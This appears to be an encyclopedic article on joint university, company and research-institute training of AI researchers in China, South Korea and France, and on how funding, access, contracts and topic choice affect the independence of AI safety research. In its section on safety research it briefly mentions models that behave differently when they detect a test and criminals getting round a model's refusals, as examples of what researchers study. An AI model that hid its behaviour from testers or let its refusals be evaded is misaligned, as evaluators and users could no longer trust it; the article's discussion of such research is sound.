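# Joint university, company and research institute training of AI researchers, and the independence of AI safety research

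## What is industry-academia-research cooperation, and why does AI training rely on it?

Industry-academia-research institute cooperation is joint research or training by companies, universities and non-university research institutes. The phrase is the usual English translation of the Chinese 产学研 and the Korean 산학연. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments and companies use this cooperation to train what policy documents call high-end AI talent. These are people who can do original AI research or lead advanced development, and they usually have a master's degree or a doctorate.

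Each party supplies something the others find hard to provide. The university admits the student, examines the thesis and grants the degree. The company brings a problem it wants solved, data from its products, compute (the processing power to train, run and study AI models) and often a job at the end. The research institute, a body with public or mixed funding, brings scientific staff and shared facilities, and often hosts students who take their degrees elsewhere. Many programmes have only two of these parties. In an industrial doctorate, for example, a company employs or co-supervises a doctoral student who stays enrolled at a university, and a research institute doesn't have to take part.

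Government is often a fourth party, and Chinese writers then add the character for government to the front of the term, making it 政产学研. In *China Artificial Intelligence Talent Training Report*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) write that government and industry supply "the research directions and funding", while universities and institutes develop students' command of AI theory and practice.

This cooperation matters for AI safety because some of the companies involved are developers, which build and sell advanced AI models. A developer that pays for a student's doctorate may also supply a supervisor, hire the student afterwards and own the system the student wants to examine.

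### From university-industry policy to the triple helix

Universities began to do research regularly, alongside teaching, in the late nineteenth century. They took on the task of contributing directly to the economy later, and this met more resistance. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own the patents on inventions from federally funded research, and the National Science Foundation funded cooperative research centres that universities ran with companies. By then, the Argentine technologist Jorge Sábato had represented government, industry and science as a triangle, with government in the lead.

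Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff (1995) gave the relation its best-known name in *The Triple Helix*. They argued that universities and companies, until then fairly separate, were taking on tasks that had mostly belonged to the other, while governments offered incentives and applied pressure.

In a longer paper in 2000, Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff compared three models of the relationship between universities, industry and government. In the statist model, government contains the other two and directs their relations, as in the Soviet Union. They considered this a failed model of development because it left too little room for initiative from below. In the laissez-faire model, the three stay in separate spheres with strong borders. In the triple helix, the spheres overlap. Each party takes on part of the others' roles, hybrid organisations form where they meet, and government encourages these arrangements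 without controlling them. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff thought that most countries were trying to reach some form of this overlap, but did not expect it to be stable, because the parties would keep renegotiating who does what.

The idea had opponents from the start. A Swedish government report, *Research 2000*, recommended that universities withdraw from direct service to industry and go back to research and teaching. The American economists Nathan Rosenberg and Richard Nelson criticised technology transfer mechanisms, arguing that patents restrict knowledge that would otherwise flow freely to companies. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff questioned whether the knowledge would reach industry at all without people and offices whose job is to find uses for it. Neither objection addresses the sharpest difficulty in AI, which is that the university may also be one of the few places able to test its partner's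 product.

China's four-party version mixes elements of these models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the State Council's work report for 2019 called for better industry-academia-research institute mechanisms with companies as the "mainstay". The central government was thus directing universities and companies to overlap, with companies in the lead.

### The case made by Zhejiang University and Baidu

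Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University argue for joint AI training, beginning with China's shortage of AI specialists. By their account, China had about half as many as the United States, and a Tsinghua University list of 2,000 influential AI scholars included 1,128 from the United States and 171 from China. Chinese universities responded by quickly opening degree programmes. By early 2021, 345 of them had an undergraduate major in AI, but the vast majority of universities had to build the discipline from scratch.

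Zhang and colleagues argue that the universities could not teach these programmes adequately. Most had little experience in designing advanced AI courses. They also lacked large, high-quality datasets, computing resources, teaching staff who knew current methods, and regular exchange with industry. As a result, students learned the mathematics of a method without running it on realistic data.

For evidence on the classroom they turn to a survey of 800 university AI teachers:

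| Difficulty | Share of teachers who reported it |
|---|---|
| The technology changes too fast for adequate course preparation | 65% |
| University computer rooms cannot handle the training of large AI models | 78% |
| Courses need material from real projects as well as textbook knowledge | up to 83% |

Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, ran this survey and supplied the figures. Zhang and colleagues call it a follow-up survey, so the 800 teachers may have already attended Baidu's own training courses. Such teachers might be unusually aware of what their universities lacked. The answers are also opinions about difficulty and do not measure how much students learned with or without a company's help.

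Company training has the opposite weakness in this account. Companies see changes in demand early and can rewrite their courses quickly, but they rely on short skills courses that do not add up to a systematic education. Zhang and colleagues use a Chinese phrase for the result, a "simple fruit platter", because nothing joins the pieces together. They conclude that neither side can train the necessary people alone, and that universities should lead in training researchers, with companies in support, while companies should lead in training people who apply existing methods. As foreign models for training researchers, they cite the Paris institute PRAIRIE, which research institutes, universities and companies founded together, and Facebook's work with New York University on a data science centre.

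Ethics is a small part of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues list ethical responsibility among the skills that a new generation of AI specialists needs. The example curriculum they reproduce, from an alliance of universities in the Yangtze River Delta, includes AI ethics as a one-credit elective, while computer vision and game theory carry two credits each.

Baidu had a stake in the conclusions. It was the "supporting unit" of the study, and several of the proposals would have benefited it directly:

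- Industry experts should hold at least half the seats on a national steering committee for AI teaching.
- Leading companies should provide at least 30% of AI courses.
- Universities and companies should train more people on Chinese software frameworks, of which Baidu's PaddlePaddle is the named example.

Students who learn on one company's framework are likely to keep using it at work, so the last proposal would help Baidu win customers. It would also promote a domestic alternative to TensorFlow and PyTorch, the American frameworks that dominated the field. Baidu and the Chinese government both want Chinese developers to depend less on those frameworks.

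The diagnosis may still be correct despite the conflict of interest, but both the shortage and the proposed remedy need support from other evidence. Teachers who lack processors need them, but a ministry could also buy them. The survey does not show that companies should help decide what universities teach.

### The gap in compute, data and staff

Evidence from outside China supports the complaint about resources. For decades companies and universities divided AI research between them, but a few companies have begun to end that division because they have better access to data, compute and skilled people, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. In 2023 Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech measured the change in a *Science* article. Thompson said academics were being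 "priced out", according to MIT Sloan, the institute's business school.

They found that in image classification, the average company model of 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough proxy for compute. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On Canada's national research computing platform, academic demand for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it. This last figure supports what Baidu's teachers said, and it comes from a source with no commercial interest in selling to them.

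The comparison of budgets is weaker. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion and the European Commission planned €1 billion. The corporate figure is global and includes much more than research, so the ratio overstates the gap in research funding, though companies would still be well ahead after a large correction.

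The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the most recent count of who builds leading models. Companies alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies and universities together built five, universities alone built one, and other bodies built two. The count uses a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which chooses models for technical advance, historical significance or high citation rates and so leaves out most ordinary academic work. These figures do not form a trend with the 2021 share of the largest models, because the two measure different things.

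Studying a leading model takes far fewer resources than building one. Of the 2025 models, 45 were available through an interface on the developer's own servers. The next most common form of release was open weights without restrictions, which means anyone may download, run and modify the trained model. A university group can examine such a model without asking the company that made it, but usually cannot see how the company produced it. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and Stanford HAI concludes that this secrecy limits outside researchers' ability to audit development and check safety claims.

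AI researchers, like compute, have moved to companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young and highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for companies, and that their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. This trend may be weakening among new PhDs, since Stanford HAI found that all of the growth in the number of new American and Canadian AI PhDs between 2022 and 2024 went into academia.

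Universities could respond to this gap by forming closer ties with companies. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) propose instead that universities stop trying to compete with corporate laboratories at the technological frontier, because they cannot succeed. They argue that universities should judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would spare universities the cost of building ever larger models, but they would still depend on companies. Chesterman and Loy observe that universities find it increasingly hard to question or reproduce systems that developers keep closed.

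Public money can close part of the gap. An American task force has proposed a public research cloud with public datasets, and the Chinese authorities have approved a national computing network that academics could use. But a public cloud cannot supply a company's records of how people use its products, or a model that the company has not yet released. Researchers need the company's cooperation to get these, and both are important for studying whether AI systems are safe.

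### Safety research, evaluation and independence

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or behaviour their makers did not intend. Researchers might study why a model confidently gives false answers, how a criminal could get round its refusals, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Some of this work can be done on paper or with a small model. Other questions arise only in large systems, because some abilities and faults appear or grow as models get larger. A university without much compute or access to large models can do little to answer these questions.

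Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their own models. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer, and may be companies, charities, government bodies or university groups. Evaluation overlaps with safety research but has a more immediate use, since a developer or regulator may rely on the results when deciding whether a model should be released.

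Research independence here means being able to choose a question, get the access needed to answer it and publish the answer without the consent of anyone the answer affects. For example, a doctoral student may want to know whether a developer's safeguards stop its model from helping with a cyberattack. If the developer co-supervises the thesis, it may steer the student towards another topic. If it agrees to the topic, it may refuse access to a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, which the student needs to tell a strong safeguard from a model that lacks the skill. If the student gets access and finds a weakness, the contract may let the developer hold back the paper.

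Chesterman and Loy use a broader concept, academic authority, by which they mean the recognised capacity of universities to produce, evaluate and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. That capacity belongs to institutions and rests on practices such as peer review and open methods. Research independence is narrower and applies to a particular project, so a reader who has the contract and the access terms can check much of it.

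By this definition, independence depends on the question being studied. A student with a developer's stipend may be fully independent when proving a theorem about learning algorithms but much less so when testing that developer's chatbot. The definition also applies to governments, because a ministry that funds an institute is an affected party when the institute studies the ministry's own use of AI. Independence does not guarantee accuracy. A developer's own staff may know a model best and report its faults honestly, but outsiders have less reason to rely on their report.

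### Five channels of influence

A partner can affect research through money, access, contracts, jobs and the choice of topic.

A partner that pays for stipends or a laboratory has influence because it can decline to renew the funding. A developer also has influence through access, because it decides who may use its unreleased models, data and spare compute, and on what terms. A contract can grant a partner publication review, the right to see, delay or object to a paper before it appears. Students, and supervisors who hope to place them in jobs, may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass a likely employer. A partner that proposes thesis problems influences research before it begins, including which problems nobody takes up.

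Some of this influence leaves records: an outsider who obtains the contract can read the review clause, and a payment may appear in a budget or in a paper's acknowledgements. There is no such record of a student's hopes of employment, or of research that nobody thought to do. Researchers who look for influence therefore often compare company-funded work with other work, but a difference between the two has more than one possible cause. A funding effect is a systematic difference in topics or conclusions caused by who paid. A selection effect arises because funders pick people who already worked that way. For example, if a developer gives grants to scholars who have always studied how to make models more reliable, and none to scholars who study harm to workers, its grantees will publish more on reliability even if no grant changed anyone's plans.

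## How do China and South Korea run joint training?

China has four main forms of joint training for AI researchers: engineering colleges shared by universities and companies, new AI institutes founded by central and city governments, state-backed laboratories that host doctoral students from partner universities, and classes or training bases that individual companies run with a university. South Korea relies mainly on ministry programmes that bring companies and universities together. In both countries a university normally awards the degree, but who admits students, supervises them and chooses their topics varies with the form of training.

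### The engineer training reform of 2022

In 2022 nine Chinese government bodies launched a reform of postgraduate engineering education. They included the Ministry of Education and the Organization Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which oversees senior appointments. Nearly 26,000 master's and doctoral students had enrolled by December 2025, according to ministry figures in *Training reform builds pool of top engineers* (Zou, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

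The reform gives companies a say in decisions that universities usually make. The government approved 41 extra engineering programmes and set a separate quota of places for each. University presidents and company leaders jointly head the teams that choose the students. Companies have supplied more than 10,000 technical problems as the main research topics, and more than 13,000 company experts act as mentors. Master's students must spend at least one year in a company and doctoral students at least two. Zou's figures cover these in-kind contributions, but not how companies and the government divide the cost.

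Zhang Baichuan, who entered China University of Petroleum in 2022, studied under this system. After his courses, he moved into a dormitory at a research institute of Sinopec, the state oil company. A company expert set his topic, according to Deep News' *Education Adapts to Technology, Talent Follows Industry Trends*, an account of Beijing's education reforms. He had to develop an environmentally friendly drilling-fluid additive that would withstand 180°C and cost less than the existing product. Zhang ran five scale-up experiments and three pilot productions with the company's technicians. He had access to equipment that few universities own and worked with people who knew the production process, but his research problem was one the company wanted solved.

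Students like Zhang can graduate on practical results, such as a product design or a new piece of equipment. Wu Gang, the ministry official in charge of postgraduate education, told reporters that solving significant engineering problems is now the main criterion for the degree, in line with China's Degree Law. The ministry's accreditation standard of November 2025 is worded more cautiously, calling major designs and new products "an important basis" for the degree, according to the summary in China University of Mining and Technology's higher-education policy digest, *高校改革与发展参考* (2025). The cautious wording fits the graduation figures better, since more than 60 students had graduated on practical results by December 2025, while the first cohort of master's graduates alone numbered over 2,000. Most students probably still wrote a conventional thesis.

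Under the same standard, company experts must hold a set share of the places at thesis defences and degree reviews, so a company that proposes a topic can help judge the result. Each college must also have a council that the university and the company are jointly responsible for. The ministry will first test accreditation at some of the existing colleges. It wants more than half of all institutions that offer postgraduate engineering degrees to have such a college by 2030 (Zhao, 2025, *Reform aims to forge 'elite engineers'*).

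Most of the companies that officials name as partners are state-owned. The Ministry of Education and the commission that supervises state-owned companies brought together eight large central state enterprises and 32 universities to set up 50 engineering colleges. State-owned companies also helped write the accreditation standard. *教育部发布《卓越工程师教育认证标准》*, Chen and Nie's report for the news site Huanqiu, lists China Electronics Technology Group and China National Petroleum Corporation among the drafters, along with four universities and Beijing's Zhongguancun Laboratory.

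AI is one field among many in this reform, so its 26,000 students are not all AI researchers. ShanghaiTech University's *电子信息（0854）改革专项专业学位直博研究生培养方案（2026级版）*, the training plan for doctoral students entering in 2026, includes AI in the degree category, but its training directions are mainly integrated circuits, electrical engineering and biomedicine. The partners include two Shanghai laboratories and a nuclear engineering institute. Harbin Institute of Technology's *卓越工程师核心课程目录*, its catalogue of core courses for the reform, opens with nuclear science and integrated circuits. The reform matters for AI mostly as a model that other programmes follow, because it makes company research topics and placements a normal part of a Chinese engineering degree.

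### New institutes in Shanghai and Beijing

The Ministry of Education and the city of Shanghai opened the Shanghai Innovation Institute in September 2024 to train doctoral students in AI. The institute selects students through training camps it runs with 31 universities. *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs* (Zhuang) reports that graduates receive a degree from their home university and a certificate from the institute. More than 3,300 people applied in the first year and about 800 gained places. *Young minds, bold dreams* (Yang, 2025) adds that 261 of these places were for the 2026 academic year, so closer to 540 students were already studying in September 2025.

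The Shanghai Innovation Institute selects students more on hackathons and practical projects than on examination scores. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Innovation Institute draws 800 doctoral students in first year* (2025), it holds four camps a year for different applicants, including one in December for people already working in industry. The institute has no compulsory semesters, minimum length of study or final examinations, and students can lead research projects.

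In its first year, the institute had 81 full-time tutors, about 130 part-time tutors and 120 industry mentors, so over a third of the people guiding students came from companies. Academic and company staff also overlap. Luo Jianlan, for example, is a full-time tutor and chief scientist at AgiBot, a Shanghai robotics company.

Students may change both their supervisor and their research topic, which Zhuang presents as a break with the usual Chinese doctorate. This freedom could protect a student from an overbearing company mentor. In an ordinary doctorate, one supervisor often controls the topic, the equipment and the letters of recommendation, so a student who leaves can lose years of work. Wang Dianyi, a first-year student, told Yang that he had moved from following his adviser's direction to "independently targeting cutting-edge problems". This is one student's account in an article about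 the institute's successes, and nobody has published figures on how many students change topic or why.

National ministries and the Shanghai government have supported the institute's computing facilities. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会) reports that more than 50 companies have signed agreements with the institute, and that it has received 500 million yuan (about $70 million) from companies, a total that combines gifts with other funding. A company that pays for a project usually expects work on a particular problem, while a gift may leave the institute free to decide how to use it.

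The institute's measures of success also shape what students are likely to work on. Its vice dean, Qiao Yu, said the institute considers downloads, numbers of users and clients, industrial impact and "strategic contributions" as well as academic influence. These measures reward building tools that people adopt more than finding faults in someone else's model, which may lead to an influential paper but won't bring in clients.

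Beijing opened a similar pair of institutions in 2024, the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The city's education authorities partnered with 31 universities and selected over 300 doctoral students from them for the first intake. Students learn mainly through research projects, and the institutions have started more than 80. Deep News describes the selection and training in detail but does not say which body awards the degree.

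Shao Bin, the research institute's dean, contrasts it with both corporate laboratories such as Google DeepMind and academic ones such as the MIT Media Lab. He wants it to connect industry, universities, research, new companies and investors on one platform. In *China's AI and global industry shift*, Gai and Yu (2025) argue that industry support shortens the time between a research result and its use. Gai teaches at the academy and so has an interest in its reputation, and the article does not compare the academy's students with those who trained elsewhere. Even if the argument is right, speed is a poor measure for research that may show a system should not be used yet.

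### Joint doctorates at state-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains doctoral students together with universities. OpenDataLab's *Join Our Team*, the recruitment page of one of the laboratory's research groups, lists eight partners, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Students have joint supervision and take part in major research projects. In its 2026 graduate recruitment notice, Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) promises large computing clusters and work on major national projects. The laboratory says it sets the research questions and connects researchers with universities, institutes and companies to work on them. The notice is for staff, but joint doctoral students who enter the same projects will probably also work on questions the laboratory has set.

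Other state-backed institutes publish more of their rules. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit body that the city's science commission set up, planned to take six joint doctoral students with Harbin Institute of Technology (哈尔滨工业大学) in 2025. The students stay registered at Harbin, and each has one supervisor there and one at the Beijing institute. The programme aims to train them around "major tasks and goals".

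Qiyuan Laboratory in Beijing is a national research institute for intelligent technology. Under the University of Science and Technology Beijing's 2025 rules (北京科技大学, 2024), the laboratory and the university write the training plan together, each student has two supervisors, and students take their courses at the university. The laboratory states that the doctorates draw on its long-term research tasks for the state (启元实验室). According to the university's 2026 notice, students "directly participate" in major national research (北京科技大学, 2026).

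Each university takes only a few students in these programmes. The University of Science and Technology Beijing expected about six Qiyuan students in 2025, and Harbin Institute of Technology planned for seven. The students all enrol in a category that does not commit them to a particular employer after graduation. They therefore have somewhat more freedom to leave than students whose employers pay for their degrees, though the laboratory still controls the equipment and the task during the research.

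### Company classes and training bases

Chinese technology companies also work with universities on teaching, before students choose a thesis topic. In April 2015, Baidu and Xi'an Jiaotong University signed a framework agreement covering a national data competition, a training plan for innovative students, and a platform that would give staff and students access to data for teaching and research (Xi'an Jiaotong University, *Xi'an Jiaotong University and Baidu signed a framework agreement*, 2015). In a second agreement in August 2018, they promised joint training programmes, AI competitions for undergraduates, and joint work on the curriculum (Xi'an Jiaotong University, *XJTU and Baidu promote strategic cooperation for AI Talent Training*, 2018).

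Some agreements create a separate company class. Tianjin University and Baidu agreed to set up joint laboratories and a "pilot class" to teach AI, big data and machine learning across disciplines. In Suzhou, the authority that runs the city's industrial park joined Baidu and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a founding member of an alliance on AI chips, software frameworks, models and applications. These announcements date from the start of each partnership, so they are good evidence of the partners' aims but not of what students learned.

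In a company class, the university still runs the degree, and the company influences the courses, data and software that students use. This influence is weaker than control over a thesis but reaches many more students. Companies also contribute to teaching nationally through the "101 Plan" in AI of China's Ministry of Education, led by Professor Zheng Nanning. Under the plan, universities, research institutes and companies produced a system of core and reference courses, as reported in China Daily's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025).

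Training bases go further, because the students live and work at the partner's site. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (上海交通大学, 2025) describes this arrangement in its admissions notice for the Qingyuan Research Institute, which it founded with SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company. Master's students spend the first year taking courses on campus. In the second year they give up their university rooms and move to the base, where they do professional practice and write their thesis until they graduate. Each student has one supervisor from the university and one from industry. The base marks the compulsory practice course, but the students must meet the same university requirements at each stage as others in the department.

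Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, hosts a base on its own premises, under a separate notice from Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025). Two further bases have city governments as partners. For Suzhou, Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) describes an institute whose council the university's president and the city's mayor chair together. For Ningbo, Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) promises projects on real industrial problems but also encourages students to propose projects of their own. The university planned 72 places at the four bases for 2026:

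| Base | Main partner | Places | Stated fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qingyuan Research Institute | SenseTime | 15 | AI for science, large language models, multimodal generation, specialised chips, medical AI |
| Ant Group base | Ant Group | 15 | AI, data security, privacy-preserving computing, blockchain |
| Suzhou institute | Suzhou city government | 20 | Sensing, AI, automation, computing |
| Ningbo institute | Ningbo city government | 22 | Control engineering |

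The right to propose a project in Ningbo is useful, but projects there are still meant to serve industry. A student whose idea no company needs would have to persuade the institute to make an exception.

### South Korea's ministry programmes

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT funds joint training in generative AI. In 2026 the ministry and its technology planning institute selected Elice Group, a Korean AI company, to lead one of the programme's consortia until December 2029, according to the technology news site DigitalToday. Elice's university partners are KAIST, Seoul National University, POSTECH and Hankuk University of Foreign Studies. At least 70 master's and doctoral students a year will work through every stage of developing a generative model, from collecting data to running the finished system.

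The consortium's four joint research projects include work on teaching software that adapts to each learner, the analysis of people's skills from several kinds of data, the reliability of AI in education, and language models small enough to run on a user's device or designed for a particular industry. These subjects are close to Elice's business, which already offers a training platform and industry-specific models. Its chief research officer, Kim Soo-in, said the aim was to secure people who can develop "next-generation AI technologies the industry needs".

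Elice will also supply a data centre, its own models and the software to manage them. This solves the shortage of compute that university groups complain about, and students will learn on a working commercial system. From 2027 the strongest researchers will go on secondment to the company. The arrangement also gives one company several kinds of influence. A student who wanted to know whether Elice's models give schoolchildren reliable answers would depend on Elice for the models, the machines and possibly a workplace.

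Universities have a larger role in the ministry's AI graduate schools. The universities admit the students and award the degrees, and the ministry contributes funding. The ministry selected the first three schools, at KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University, in 2019.

A wider agreement followed in April 2026. The government brought four science and technology institutes together with 16 companies to speed up the use of AI in regional industries, according to CDO Magazine's *South Korea Launches Industry-Academia AI Framework to Drive Regional Transformation* (2026). Each institute will open joint research centres in fields that match the industries around it:

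- KAIST will work on defence and biotechnology.
- GIST will work on energy and batteries.
- DGIST will work on robotics and semiconductors.
- UNIST will work on shipbuilding and materials.

The internet company Kakao announced a separate fund of 50 billion won over five years for AI training, start-ups and courses for employees in regional industries. The April agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which normally records intentions. The rules for students at the new centres will depend on what each institute and company agrees later.

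### Safety in the stated topics and courses

Safety teaching is hard to identify in Chinese programmes because 安全 means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). In the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), the translators chose between the two words case by case. A programme with 安全 in its name may therefore teach students to stop hackers stealing data, to stop a model giving dangerous advice, or both.

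The Ant Group base, for example, has "AI and 安全" in its name. The company and the university had already founded a joint research centre under the same name, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Artificial Intelligence (上海交通大学人工智能学院) announced in December 2024. Besides AI in general, the base's stated fields are data security, privacy-preserving computing and blockchain. These mostly concern protecting information, so they overlap only partly with AI safety research, which also covers what a model does when nobody has attacked it.

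The clearest safety programme is at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The lab recruits doctoral students jointly with Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, and its recruitment notice (*上海 AI Lab × 上交 / 复旦 / 浙大 联合培养博士生招生*) is entirely about the safety and trustworthiness of large language models. The supervisor, Liu Dongrui, works on safety evaluation, attacks and defences, alignment (making a model act as its makers intend) and interpretability (studying how a model's internal workings produce its answers). His group tries to make models safer by understanding and adjusting those workings. Strong interns can move into the doctoral programme.

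The same laboratory's general recruitment notice gives large models, machine learning theory and reinforcement learning as examples of its research directions but does not mention safety. Anyone who relied on that list would have missed a whole doctoral programme. Other institutes' lists may also be incomplete. The Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院) has five research areas: cognitive, situational, embodied and scientific intelligence, and AI infrastructure. Safety is not among them, but the institute's press page includes a report that it released a large-scale interpretability framework in its first year, and safety researchers use such tools.

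Recent work at the Shanghai Innovation Institute leans towards building and applying models. In its research news, 14 items dated between 9 April and 11 June 2026 cover subjects such as robots, speech, drug design and video understanding, and none has AI safety in its title. One item introduces a test of how well AI models handle virus genomes. That ability could help both vaccine research and misuse, but the institute presents the test as a measure of whether the models understand viruses. The 14 items are a small part of the 85 in the list, so they indicate an emphasis but cannot rule out safety research elsewhere in the institute.

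Qiyuan Laboratory lists evaluating intelligent technology and writing standards among its research fields. Evaluation could include safety testing, but it could equally mean measuring how well a system performs a task. None of the five fields at SenseTime's base is safety. In South Korea, the Elice project on reliability comes closest to safety research, and the fields of the four regional science institutes are all industrial.

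Safety is therefore easier to find at China's state-backed laboratories than at company-run bases. There are too few programmes to tell why. The difference might reflect what companies want from students, or just the interests of a few supervisors at the laboratories.

### The state as a setter of research topics

Chinese authorities influence a student's topic long before the student meets a supervisor. The Ministry of Education controls the number of places. Both universities that described their 2025 places with Qiyuan Laboratory said the final number depended on the ministry's allocation. Government bodies also decide which fields get new colleges and institutes. In April 2025, Beijing's Communist Party committee set up a leading group to plan education, science and the training of skilled people together. A deputy director of the city's education commission told Deep News that "talent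 must follow industry trends".

National goals also appear in the rules for individual programmes. The first heading of the engineering accreditation standard covers Party leadership and service to national strategic needs. The University of Science and Technology Beijing expects its Qiyuan graduates to have "the correct political direction" as well as knowledge of their field. Such wording is common in Chinese degree rules and does not by itself bar students from any subject. Assigning students to state research tasks has a more direct effect, because it determines their thesis topic.

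The state and the companies often want the same things. The 2026 action plan, which five central government bodies issued together, proposes that research universities, leading technology companies and national laboratories train the best AI researchers together. Zhang and colleagues' first policy recommendation was also a training system "that serves national strategies". In the engineer training reform, a company can itself be part of the state, since state-owned companies have products to sell and also belong to the government.

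A doctoral student at Qiyuan Laboratory may therefore be independent of companies but not of the government, because a state laboratory supplies the task, the equipment and one of the two supervisors. The published rules show who proposes the research, but they are not evidence that any authority has suppressed a safety result. This dependence can exist for years without a conflict.

State control can also support safety research. A government can pay for tests that no company would fund, and a state laboratory can examine a private developer's model without needing that developer's money. The laboratory is most independent when the government's interests differ from the developer's, such as when officials want to know whether a chatbot breaks the rules, and less so when those interests align. The Shanghai Innovation Institute runs AI models on Chinese chips as part of a national effort to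 rely less on foreign technology, so neither its public nor its corporate backers would gain from a finding that those systems were less safe than rival systems.

South Korea's government leaves more of the detail to companies. The ministry decides to train people in generative AI and picks the consortium, but the projects stay close to the lead company's own work. In the April 2026 agreement, the government linked each science institute to the industries of its region. At KAIST, one of those industries is defence, where the government is usually both sponsor and customer, so researchers there may have to satisfy it in both roles.

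## How do Europe, North America and Singapore run it?

In Europe, North America and Singapore, as in China and South Korea, a university normally grants the degree. The programmes differ mainly in who employs the student. French and Singaporean companies hire doctoral students directly, with state help. In Sweden, company employees and university-based students attend the same graduate school, which a private foundation pays for. Finland, the United Kingdom and Canada place students in universities and involve companies in the programmes. The United States has no comparable national scheme, so companies reach students through fellowships, internships, sponsored laboratories and professors who also work for them.

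### The CIFRE doctorate in France

France has subsidised industrial doctorates since 1981 through the CIFRE (*convention industrielle de formation par la recherche*, or industrial agreement for training through research). The ANRT, an association of companies and research bodies, runs the scheme for the research ministry. It awarded 1,857 agreements in 2024, and the government wants 2,150 a year by 2027, according to Université PSL's *Webinaire sur les dispositifs CIFRE et COFRA* (2026), slides for researchers at a group of Paris universities. The scheme covers every discipline. In 2024, 43% of the agreements were in engineering and 27% were in the humanities and social sciences.

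A CIFRE doctorate goes through six steps:

1. The company and a public laboratory write the research programme together. Either may have the idea first, as USPN's *Lettre de cadrage du dispositif CIFRE/COFRA* (2026), the guidance of a university north of Paris, makes clear. The topic must fit the company's own research and development goals.
2. The company finds a candidate with a master's degree whom it has employed for no more than nine months. It sends the ANRT the topic, the candidate's record and letters of commitment from itself, the laboratory and the university's doctoral school.
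3. An academic researcher judges the topic, the laboratory and the candidate. A regional research official checks the company's finances and its capacity to support a student. A committee that meets once a month then decides.
4. The company signs one contract with the ANRT for the subsidy and another with the laboratory. The second contract covers the student's time, the laboratory's costs, ownership of the results, confidentiality and publication.
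5. The company hires the student permanently or for 36 months, on at least €27,600 a year before tax in 2026. The student works only on the research and might spend half the time at each site, though some spend 70% at the company.
6. The company, the laboratory and the student sign a progress report for the ANRT every year. The university examines the thesis and grants the degree.

The company has the most influence at the start, when it selects the student and accepts the topic. The laboratory gains influence later because it supervises the research. None of the assessment criteria that Université PSL lists concerns the student's freedom to publish a result that would hurt the employer.

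A December 2025 decree tightened the fourth step. Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026* explains that the company and the laboratory must now sign their contract before the thesis starts, so a student no longer has to begin while they are still negotiating over the results. USPN adds that the employer must attach this contract to its agreement with the state. The authorities will therefore have the publication terms of every new CIFRE on record, although outsiders may not be able to see them.

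The government wants the scheme to grow. In DGRI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), the research ministry's annual account of its work, an official says that companies spent €40 billion on research and development in 2024, but only about €1 billion of that went to joint work with public laboratories. He wants more CIFRE students as one remedy. But their share of first-year doctoral students fell by one percentage point in the year to autumn 2025, to 7%, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche (2026).

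### What the company pays

Université Grenoble Alpes promotes the scheme to companies with a worked example. It assumes a salary of €30,000, slightly above the legal minimum:

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Gross salary | €30,000 |
| Salary with social charges of 41% | €42,300 |
| Less the ANRT subsidy | −€14,000 |
| Less the research tax credit | −€13,566 |
| Cost left to the company | €14,734 |

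France also gives companies a tax credit worth 30% of their eligible research spending, which includes an allowance for running costs. The university multiplies the €42,300 in salary and social charges by 1.40 to add this allowance, which gives €59,220, and then subtracts the flat €14,000 subsidy. The credit is 30% of the remaining €45,220, or €13,566. Together the subsidy and the credit cover about 65% of the salary and social charges, leaving the company to pay €14,734 (the university prints €14,737). Taxpayers therefore pay most of the cost of employing someone whose topic must serve the company's research goals.

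The example leaves out several expenses. The university includes the allowance for running costs when calculating the tax credit, but does not include the running costs themselves in the company's spending. A company that spent the full allowance of €16,920 would pay about €31,700 a year. Laboratories also charge companies for supervision, equipment and travel. The École normale supérieure, a member of Université PSL, asks for at least €45,000 over three years, or €15,000 a year. Adding this to the Grenoble figure doubles it to about €29,700, though a separate tax credit may return 40% to 50% of what a public laboratory invoices.

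The company must also pay for its own supervisor's time and for compute. Compute costs little in many disciplines, but a student who trains large models could easily use more than a year's salary in compute. Although the worked example gives a fair estimate of the cost of employing the student, it is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of an AI doctorate.

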